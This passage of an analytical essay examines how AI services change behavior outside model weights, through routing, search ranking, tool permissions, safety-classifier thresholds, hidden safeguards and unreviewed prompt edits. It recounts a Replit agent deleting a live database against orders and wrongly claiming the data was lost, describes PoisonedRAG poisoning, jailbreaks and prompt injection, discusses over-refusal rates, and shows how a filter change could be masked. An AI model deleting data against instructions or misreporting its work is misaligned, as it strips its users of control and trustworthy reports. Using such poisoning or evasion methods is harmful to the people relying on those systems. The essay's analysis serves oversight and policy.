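With $r$ at 0.8 percent and 50 separately routed requests, the chance of at least one misrouted request is 33 percent, and most of those affected get a single odd answer. If the 50 requests instead form five conversations of ten, and each conversation stays wherever it was first routed, the chance falls to 4 percent, but anyone affected gets ten bad answers in a row. The overall share of misrouted requests is the same in both cases, so a dashboard that showed only this share would not reveal the difference, and people who had long bad conversations would seem to everyone else to be exaggerating.

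Two other faults overlapped with this one. A misconfigured group of servers occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. A compiler bug sometimes dropped the top candidate in the step that selects the most probable words. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and holds them to strict standards of equivalence, so it has to check an infrastructure change on each of them.

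Anthropic's tests missed the problem. In passages quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with a routine load-balancing change made the same day. On September 9, Anthropic still wrote on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be fair as an average over the month, but it describes the worst hour poorly. Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on the live systems, where routing faults can show up.

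A routing fault is much easier to notice when it stops answers. On December 14, 2025, a network routing mistake dropped traffic to some Claude models, and engineers reversed it after 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). The misrouted Sonnet 4 requests still returned answers, and that fault lasted 30 days. Customers had little chance of diagnosing it, since none of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied includes a request's route in its API responses.

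### What the model reads before it answers

Misrouting changes which model answers, while a change to retrieval gives the same model different material. In a typical search, the model writes a query and a search service gathers candidate pages. The service drops pages from sites its source list excludes, ranks the rest and passes the top few to the model, which can't use the others.

Suppose the service scores four pages for relevance to the voter's question about how the candidates for governor differ on schools, then passes the two highest-scoring ones to the model.

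| Page | Relevance | Score with a 0.05 bonus for campaign sites |
|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| State election office | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One candidate's campaign blog | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Student newspaper | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The bonus changes the model's sources from the newspaper and the election office to the campaign blog and the newspaper. Nobody has blocked the election office, and each sentence of the answer may still be accurate, with real citations. The numbers are invented, but search services commonly rank pages by scores of this kind, and a small bonus can change the ranking when scores are close.

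Companies can also add sources for only some users. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI began adding live event search to ChatGPT, with links to ticket providers. The company rolled it out gradually to free and paid users in the United States, but not to business plans, so two people asking about concerts on the same evening could get answers based on different sources.

Standing instructions can also steer a search. In February 2025, an xAI prompt instructed Grok to ignore certain sources. A model can also pick up a search habit that nobody wrote down, as Grok 4 apparently did. In July 2025, when users asked for its view on a contested subject, it searched X for Elon Musk's posts and answered accordingly. Shapiro (2025), in *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*, describes tests by Howard and by the writer Ramez Naam. Howard asked about Israel and Palestine in a fresh chat without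 custom instructions, and reported that Grok focused "nearly entirely" on finding out what Musk thought. In another test, replacing the word "conflict" with "situation" made the references to Musk disappear.

These screenshots and one-off trials show that the behavior occurred and that others could reproduce it, but not how often it occurred. The one-word test is particularly uncertain because a single changed answer could be chance. Howard also found no system prompt instruction for Grok to consult its owner. Grok's explanation, when asked, was that Musk's influence made his insights central to its reasoning, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence of the cause.

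xAI later gave an explanation that fits the missing instruction. Asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, recalled that xAI had built it, and searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could match them. The edited prompt told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and the company posted the new text publicly.

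In controlled experiments, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) added false texts to collections of millions of documents that a model searched before answering. Each text was written to rank highly for one chosen question and lead the model to one chosen wrong answer. Five planted texts per question produced that answer about 90 percent of the time. The system passed the five top-ranked texts to the model, so the planted ones could fill every place, and the attack worked less well when the system passed on more. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model saw only the top-ranked texts. The questions had short factual answers, though, and the attack might work less well on subjects the model knows well.

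On the open web, where planted pages compete with others, measurements disagree. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in 33 percent of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found such claims in only 5 percent of 416 answers from four chatbots, and links to the network's sites or similar ones in 8 percent. NewsGuard tested claims that the network was known to push and asked some leading questions, which probably raised its figure. Alyukov and colleagues think the links appear mainly where few reliable pages cover a subject. That agrees with the laboratory result, since a planted page has most influence when few others compete for the same places. Removing a few good outlets from a source list could have the same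 effect, even if nobody planted any pages.

### From advice to action

To use a tool, a model writes a request in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. If the tool permissions allow it, the surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues writing. Someone who asks a chatbot to tell the landlord about a leak gets a draft if the model can't send email, but if it can, the model sends the message to the landlord. The weights and the wording of the message can be the same in both cases.

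An incident in July 2025 shows how much damage an agent's tool permissions can allow. Replit, a software company, offers a coding agent that builds and runs apps. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it on a project when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered, but he later got it back.

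Lemkin's order was text in the conversation, which the model could fail to follow, and the agent had permission to delete records throughout. Masad's remedies changed the permissions. Replit would separate test databases from live ones, and it was working on a mode in which the agent could only chat and plan. That mode would make the agent an adviser again without changing the model.

The effect of one permission also depends on the agent's other permissions. According to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, users can decide for each project which websites the agent may reach and can supply lists of allowed or forbidden sites. OpenAI warns that internet access can leak credentials such as passwords and expose the model to prompt injection, in which text on a page acts as an instruction. Private files are at risk of leaking mainly when an agent can both read them and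 go online, so someone reviewing a request to add one website to the allowed list would need to know what else the agent can already do.

Removing a tool can take a service away just as quickly. If an operator switched off search in the voter's app, the model would fall back on what it learned in training and might not know who is running. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for May 28, 2026 describe an update that made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers easier to read and also removed canvas, a separate workspace for editing documents and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking. Paying users could keep canvas for a limited time through older models. OpenAI largely replaced it by moving writing and coding into the chat itself, but anyone whose work depended on canvas had to find another way, and a customer reading the note for news about the model's style could easily have missed the removal.

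### One behavior, several layers

Sensitive conversations show most clearly how a company can reach the same behavior by different means. In 2025, OpenAI used routing to make ChatGPT respond more carefully to people at risk. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes another method. OpenAI changed the model's weights by training it to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. It also added "safety summaries", which work like a retrieval source. These are short notes about earlier conversations that the system keeps for a limited time and shows the model when a serious risk arises.

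In OpenAI's hardest internal tests, the rate of safe responses in long conversations rose by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50 percent gain could be from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. Anthropic, as described earlier, addressed similar weaknesses in Fable 5 largely by editing the claude.ai system prompt. In each case, a user would see a gentler, more cautious chatbot but couldn't tell which part had changed.

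Changes outside the model can also make its behavior worse. In 2025 users complained that Claude had got worse, and the causes were in routing, server settings and a compiler. Anthropic traced similar complaints in 2026 to reasoning effort, lost history and a line in the prompt, none of which affected the API. The same model can also come with different filters depending on which company sells access to it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, which OpenAI's own API does not have.

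Suppose a company requires a second person to approve every change to the weights or the system prompt, and its staff always follow the rule. An engineer can still add the 0.05 bonus for campaign sites to the ranking without approval or an entry in the approval log, because the rule doesn't cover ranking. The next voter who asks about the governor's race then gets an answer based partly on a candidate's blog.

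## Can safety classifiers decide what people may say?

The ranking bonus changes which pages an answer draws on, while a safety classifier can stop the answer altogether or send the question to a weaker model. The voter can still argue with neighbors or post elsewhere, but the classifier determines which subjects the system will help with, and that matters to anyone who does much of their reading and writing through a chatbot.

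### How text becomes a score

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, all of them at Anthropic, describe a filter that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Claude writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe, a very cheap kind of classifier, multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. If $x$ stands for the activations, $w$ for the probe's weights and $b$ for a constant, the probe produces a raw score $z$, and a standard formula turns that into a probability $p$ that the exchange is harmful:

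$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe adds almost no cost, because the model has already computed the activations. It also averages its scores over recent tokens, so one alarming word rarely triggers anything. When the average passes a first threshold, which happened for about 5.5 percent of traffic, the system passes the exchange to a second classifier, a small Claude model with extra training for this job. That model reads the answer next to the question, since an answer that looks harmless alone may not be harmless as a reply to that request. The final score mixes the two:

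$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the second classifier gives it −1. The combined score is 0.65, which the formula converts to a probability of 66 percent. The system would block the exchange if the threshold were 60 percent, but allow it if the threshold were 70 percent.

In their experiments, the researchers set the threshold so that the filter refused 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The threshold therefore reflects how much blocking they would tolerate, rather than the point at which text becomes dangerous.

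Anthropic has published low refusal rates for its classifiers on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues ran the newer system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, meaning that the system scored requests without affecting what users saw. It would have refused 0.05 percent of them.

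Much of this nearly eightfold fall from 0.38 percent probably came from different thresholds and better training, since the same researchers measured only 0.073 percent for their own rebuild of the older design. The gains in efficiency and resistance to attack are clearer. The new system needs 3.5 percent of the older one's computing power, and testers who attacked it for about 1,700 hours found one serious weakness.

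### How a company adds a category

Constitutional classifiers are named for a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. A language model writes examples of allowed and blocked conversations, and engineers train the classifier on them. The 2025 researchers added a filter for dangerous chemistry by writing a new constitution and training on it. The method is not specific to weapons, and the same steps would produce a working filter from a constitution that forbade criticism of the governor.

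Training a classifier on a new subject takes days or weeks, but there are faster ways to add one. A new entry in a keyword list works within seconds, but the list blocks every message that contains the word, including a pupil's history homework. A company can also use a general language model as the filter and put the rules in its prompt. Adding a category then takes one more paragraph.

Cloud platforms give some of these controls to their customers. The default filter on Microsoft's Azure sorts text into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and customers can adjust how severe the text must be before the filter blocks it. Google's cloud has similar settings for each type of harm. Amazon's Bedrock service lets a customer describe a "denied topic" in a sentence or two. A bank might use this to keep its chatbot from giving investment advice, and a newspaper's owner could use it to block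 questions about a government minister. The AI developer's staff would not have made the change, so that company's internal approval rule would not apply. The newspaper's readers might never learn whose filter had blocked their questions.

### What a threshold trades

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its filter blocks messages that score above a threshold, so raising the threshold makes the filter looser. At a high threshold, it catches 80 percent of the dangerous messages and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest. At a low threshold, it catches 95 percent and wrongly blocks 2 percent.

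| Per day | High threshold (loose) | Low threshold (tight) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages caught | 800 | 950 |
| Dangerous messages missed | 200 | 50 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 999 | 19,980 |
| Share of blocked messages that are harmless | 56% | 95% |
| Share of all messages blocked | 0.18% | 2.09% |

Both filters are fairly accurate, but most of the messages they block are harmless. Dangerous messages are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones leads to more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

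Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 150 more dangerous messages and blocks 18,981 more harmless ones, or about 127 for each extra catch. The move makes sense only if missing one dangerous message is at least about 127 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Almost anyone would say that it is if the message asks for help with a biological weapon, but hardly anyone would if it is a rude joke about a politician. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore judging, for everyone, how harmful each kind of error is.

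Wrongful blocks also fall unevenly, on users whose messages resemble the forbidden ones. The day after Anthropic released Fable 5, asking "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, though the same question got a normal answer within days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

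When a company lowers the threshold on a weapons classifier, the additional people it flags are mostly students, nurses and chemists. With an extremism classifier, they would mostly be people with angry but lawful opinions. A company could therefore restrict a good deal of political speech without adding a political category, by lowering the threshold on a category it already has.

### Blocking a whole subject

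Suppose someone at the invented service adds a category for a political topic that makes up 0.5 percent of traffic, or 5,000 messages a day, and blocks all of it. If none of these messages are dangerous, the share of all messages blocked rises from 0.18 to 0.68 percent at the high threshold and from 2.09 to 2.58 percent at the low one. Blocking everyone who asks about the topic therefore raises the overall rate by only about half a percentage point.

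An attentive engineer would still notice the first of those increases, because the rate nearly quadruples. The second is easier to mistake for the effect of a busy news week. Someone could also hide the change completely by switching the service from the low threshold to the high one on the day it blocks the topic. The overall rate would then fall from 2.09 to 0.68 percent, and the company could truthfully announce that it had cut refusals by two-thirds.

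Companies block whole subjects, sometimes openly and for defensible reasons. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Using a very broad filter let the company release the model for everything else weeks or months earlier. Anthropic told users about the block and narrowed the filter in August.

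An overall refusal rate doesn't show which subjects a model refuses to discuss. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), an outside study, tracked refusals from July to September 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the time, GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent, and DeepSeek's model was in between, at 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. But DeepSeek's refusals centered on matters sensitive in China, such as freedom of speech there and the political persecution of intellectuals.

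### One model, two products

A company can also sell one model as two products with different safety filters. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to anyone, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

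The benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* fit that description. On most tests, including programming, office work and reading charts, Anthropic gives Fable's score and adds one for Mythos only where Fable's safeguards interfere. On a test of scientific research tasks, the two are less than a point apart, at 74.6 and 75.3 percent. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic reports only Mythos's results.

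According to *Same model, different safeguards* (Nachez, 2026), Anthropic described the safeguards on the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a configuration overlay applied while the model runs, separate from the weights. If the 5.2 pair works the same way, editing that overlay could give the public a system that Anthropic offers only to vetted customers.

The pair also shows that a company can apply different filters to different customers of the same model. Anthropic does this by checking who the customer is and what the work is for, which seems sensible for hacking tools. The same arrangement could let a politician's staff ask questions that their opponents could not. The product would appear to work for both sides, and neither could discover the difference without comparing answers.

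### China's rules on refusals

Anthropic describes its filters as protection against misuse. China's government also openly treats such filters as a way to control speech. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, has set out tests for such content since November 2025. It mainly concerns services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. The service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out "illegal and unhealthy information", and it must answer all others. The organizations that drafted the standard include Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research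 institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Keyword lists are part of the system. The standard grew out of a 2024 document with separate sections on a keyword library and on test questions about refusing to answer. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has translated that document. According to a summary by the website Tech Jack Solutions, the new standard requires a company to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse. Testers draw 300, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them, or 285. The standard is formally a recommendation, but according to the summary it becomes an obligation in practice when regulators refer to it in enforcement. CSET's translators are less sure that its stricter parts will be binding in practice, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

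The duty to answer everything else gives companies a reason to prefer evasive answers to plain refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models and found that 23 percent of replies to political requests were evasive in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. These replies might point the user to official channels or hedge too heavily to help. An auditor who counted only outright refusals would underestimate the restriction in Chinese. A count of refusals may also miss rerouting, because a user whom a classifier sends to a weaker model still gets an answer.

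These tests measure the whole deployed model, so the evasions may come from training, a system prompt or a filter. Researchers can still look for political motives. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a request and asking again. If the model now answers, the political content probably caused the refusal, whereas the model should refuse to give a bomb recipe with or without that content. The test works less well when the political content is itself the reason for concern, as in a request for fake ballots.

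The Chinese standard also requires one person to label each piece of safety training data and a different person to review and approve it. This kind of multi-party approval can catch a careless or rebellious employee. But both employees apply the same company policy, so the approval helps users only as far as that policy does, and it doesn't protect people whose questions the model refuses.

### Speed and secrecy

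The best argument for letting companies tighten filters quickly is that attackers also move quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. By June 30, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the government lifted the controls.

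A company that needed several signatures for every filter change would respond more slowly in a crisis, and that delay would be hard to defend during an attack on a power grid. Anthropic now proposes to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) of the most severe kind, such as one that someone is using to attack power grids or banks.

The episode is weaker evidence that filters can be changed within minutes, though, because training the classifier took more than two weeks. Anthropic's immediate response was to shut off access, which needs no new filter. Only cruder filter changes, such as lowering a threshold or adding a keyword, take minutes.

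It also shows how pressure from a government can change a filter. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it considered the reported technique routine defensive work. It tightened the filter anyway, and the new classifier flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic published an account of this cybersecurity case. A government could apply the same pressure over answers about a protest, and the company might have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

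One security argument for hiding a filter's blocks is that an attacker who sees each block can adjust the request and retry until it gets through. Anthropic used this argument to justify the hidden limit on AI development requests in Fable 5. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said that visible safeguards need time to become robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and ship sooner, with very few false positives.

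Under that limit, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective through methods such as changing the prompt, steering its activations or making small adjustments to its weights, according to the system card as quoted in the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). Press accounts described the limit as a switch to a weaker model, which the system card ruled out. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, which at the invented service would be 300 messages a day, far too few to notice in an overall rate.

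The essay makes a strong objection to the security argument. If hidden limits resist attack better, Anthropic should have used them for biology and hacking, where it fears the worst harm, but it told users about those blocks. Users who can't see a block also can't report a mistaken one, so the company loses complaints that would help it correct the filter, and the filter could spread to related subjects without anyone outside noticing. One reader replied that a foreign government would soon learn to recognize the weakened answers, so the secrecy would mostly fool ordinary people. Another doubted this, since someone who has never seen the model at full strength has nothing to compare it with. It is hard to tell from outside who is right, but if the second reader is, the secrecy works equally well on competitors, graduate students and journalists.

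Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers they studied ties its content policy to a particular model version. So even when a company publishes its rules, a user whose question was blocked in March can't determine which version of the rules the filter was enforcing.

### Tightening and loosening

Requiring a second person's approval to loosen a filter, but not to tighten it, is mostly right for weapons and hacking. Loosening a filter by mistake might help someone build a weapon, while tightening it by mistake annoys people until somebody fixes it.

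It fails when the blocking is itself the harm. If the invented service blocks 5,000 political messages a day in the last week before an election, restoring the answers afterwards doesn't give those voters the information in time. It can also be hard to tell whether a change tightens or loosens the classifier. The pair of edits that blocked the political topic and raised the general threshold would look like a loosening to anyone who watched only the overall block rate, and a reviewer might approve it to help frustrated users.

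Loosening and tightening a filter therefore deserve the same scrutiny, though some changes can be reviewed after they take effect. Lowering the threshold of an existing weapons filter could take effect at once, with a second person checking it within hours and the old value returning automatically if nobody confirms the new one. Adding a category or widening an existing definition should wait for approval, because these changes extend the filter to new subjects. Exempting emergencies from approval would carry its own risks, but the exemption would rarely be needed. The Fable 5 classifier took more than two weeks to train, which left ample time for a second person to approve it. Anthropic is also creating a team to watch for reported jailbreaks around the clock, so a second person should be available at any hour.

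The second person who approves a change can see the threshold and test results while the company keeps both secret from the public, including attackers. The company can still disclose which subjects it filters, since an attacker gains little from learning that a chatbot has a biology filter. Anthropic named its biology, cybersecurity and distillation filters when it launched Fable 5, and part of the essay's complaint was that the announcement left out the filter on AI development.

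A published list of categories does not show what speech each one covers. "Extremism" could cover a bomb threat or a leaflet calling for a strike, and only the constitution and the training examples would show which. Those documents would also help an attacker most, so the companies have a good reason to withhold the text that would reveal a political filter.

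## Which of these could one employee change today?

Companies seldom publish who can edit a prompt, a threshold or a routing rule. Outsiders learn most about this when something goes wrong and the company has to explain it, as xAI has had to do twice after unapproved edits to Grok's system prompt.

### Two edits to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users asked the chatbot who spread the most misinformation on X and found in its reasoning an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help (Nolan 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).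 He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

On this account, one employee could change Grok's answers for everyone, and only custom prevented it. VentureBeat reported that a former xAI engineer publicly asked whether people could really edit the prompt without review. Babuschkin wished the employee had asked first, which suggests that people could.

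Babuschkin also said that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users read its prompts and they had caught the line. But they caught it only after it went live, and it was easy to catch because it named two famous men in a plain sentence. A small bonus in a search ranking would have been much harder to spot.

The second edit went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. For several hours, Grok's account on X brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about a baseball player's pay, a streaming service's name and a photo from a dog show. Musk had often repeated this unfounded claim. Late the next day, xAI said that "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025)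 quotes xAI as saying that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident".

So by May, xAI had a review process for prompts, but it's unclear whether the company introduced it after the February edit or whether the February employee had skipped it. The process may have been a written instruction to staff, or software that refused any change without a second person's approval. "Circumvented" could mean that someone ignored the instruction, or that someone had enough privileges to override the software. In the first case xAI needed a technical block, and in the second it needed fewer people with those privileges.

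Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three fixes the company promised. The company would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. It would also have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

### Doubts about xAI's account

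xAI never said who made the May edit. Gizmodo pointed out that the statement strongly implied an insider without saying that an employee did it. Newsday (2025) and other outlets did attribute it to an employee, and xAI's promise to restrict "xAI employees" points the same way. The phrase "rogue employee", however, came from Grok itself, in a reply to xAI's post that NDTV's *A Rogue Employee Tweaked My Prompts* quotes. A chatbot doesn't know who edited its instructions, so its reply adds nothing to the company's statement.

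Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* raises a more serious doubt about xAI's promised checks. Musk often shared claims about the persecution of white South Africans, and did so again the day after the incident began. That isn't evidence that he ordered the edit, but a second approver is much less useful if the author of a change and its approver both take orders from the person who wants it. Outsiders don't know who made the edit, so they can't tell whether the checks would have prevented it.

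Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. If she is right, people noticed the edit because of that mistake.

There is also some evidence of changes outside the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The outlet suspected further training or an adjustment to the model's output probabilities. Different search results could also explain the change, and the article gives no numbers. When someone called for openness about these other controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point."

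In July 2025, after a code update restored the retired instructions behind Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, a congressional task force wrote to xAI. It cited the company's promise from May and asked which checks and measures xAI had actually enacted (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office).

### What the published rules cover

xAI's later safety documents don't settle that question. In a risk framework dated August 2025, xAI (2025) named system prompts among its safeguards and said that it watches Grok's public replies so it can respond quickly. In the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) still counts prompts and filters as safeguards. It lists insiders among the threats its security must address, and says it gives staff access according to their roles and keeps that access to a minimum. But it states no rule on who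 may edit a prompt or who must review the edit. xAI may keep such a rule in internal documents.

Anthropic has published more, mostly about weights. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, a set of protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its report on those protections describes "two-party control", in which an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. For code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews on some changes, a cryptographic signature on every edit, and a designated team for the most critical parts.

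Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop theft, and two-party control wouldn't apply to an engineer rewriting a system prompt or lowering a threshold.

The ASL-3 standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders" from its scope, under a revision that took effect on May 14, 2025, according to Anthropic's update log (2026). The company defines them as insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That presumably includes many of the engineers who keep Claude running.

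Two other published rules deal more directly with everyday production changes. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to require code review for production code and have its security team review infrastructure changes. The May 2025 report also says that outside companies hosting Claude must have "multi-party code review" and approval controls for deploying models. Whether rules like these cover a prompt or a threshold depends on where the company stores it. A prompt kept with the program's code would normally go through code review, but a threshold in a configuration store might not.

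The strongest published language is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers should show that even malicious insiders with the most access couldn't use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to account for people modifying models without authorization, and would probably need controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it can't commit to it alone. A slanted answer about a governor's race would also fall well short of the catastrophes the policy addresses.

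Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for concerning behavior by insiders, among other things. Such logs could show who made a bad change, but they wouldn't prevent it from taking effect.

Companies have a reason to publish little about their controls, because the details could help attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) omits some details partly for this reason, but all full-time employees can read the complete version, so the omissions do little to protect against a faction among the staff.

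Independent evaluators have seen more, but they have mostly examined a different danger. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, read the unredacted text of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the evidence generally clear. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), also based on non-public material, found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. So evaluators with inside access do contradict the company, but both reviews concern what the model might do, not which employees can edit a prompt or a filter.

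Anthropic had no outside review of this kind for its August 2026 risk report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, had the power to request one but hadn't.

That report disclosed that Anthropic's biology filters did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors who were giving feedback on its models between May 2025 and April 2026, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A configuration switch meant for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the logs, so nobody received an alert. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no misuse. This wasn't strictly a production change, because the contractors were not the public. Still, a single setting disabled a filter and its logs, and the public doesn't know how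 many people could have changed it.

### When the second reviewer is an AI

Multi-party approval was a simpler idea when people wrote and reviewed all the changes. Claude now writes about 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

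Several AI agents review every proposed change, each looking for one kind of problem. Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and some entire codebases require a person's approval. Elsewhere, Claude can review and merge code. The company logs each automated approval and the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

The number of people who agree to a change then depends on who starts it and who approves it.

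| Who starts the change | Who writes it | Who approves it | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Engineer | Second engineer | 2 |
| Engineer | AI agent | Second engineer | 2 |
| Engineer | AI agent | AI reviewers | 1 |
| AI agent responding to an alert | AI agent | Engineer | 1 |
| AI agent responding to an alert | AI agent | AI reviewers | 0 |

If an engineer asks Claude for a change and other Claude agents approve it, the change has been written, reviewed and logged, but no second person has agreed to it. Clinton says human engineers still own "final approval" but doesn't explain what that means for code that Claude reviews and merges.

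AI reviewers can read every change, however many there are. With automated review, the share of proposed changes at Anthropic that receive substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. The company estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents.

Clinton also argues that narrow, separate agents don't share biases and blind spots. This is more convincing for biases that come from their instructions than for those that come from the underlying model, because agents that run on the same model can miss the same thing. But human and automated reviewers both missed the Claude Code caching bug, so human review alone isn't enough either.

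Clinton lists the threats that Anthropic designed these reviews to stop, which are hijacked agents, poisoned outside software and ordinary security flaws. The list doesn't include deliberate edits by employees, such as a new line in a system prompt that favors one politician. A capable AI reviewer might well object to that line, but someone would first have to give a reviewer that job. Review agents also work from instructions that staff write, so whoever can edit those instructions can affect what gets through. A second person can refuse the change or complain to others in the company, and has to answer for approving a bad one.

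Reviewing a sample of changes afterwards is also weak protection against a single edit. Clinton gives no sampling rate, but suppose people read a random 5 percent of automated approvals. If an agent makes the same mistake in 50 changes, there is a 92 percent chance that someone reads at least one of them, compared with a 5 percent chance for one deliberate edit. Anthropic samples risky code more heavily, but this makes the edit more likely to be read only if the company classes the edited file as risky.

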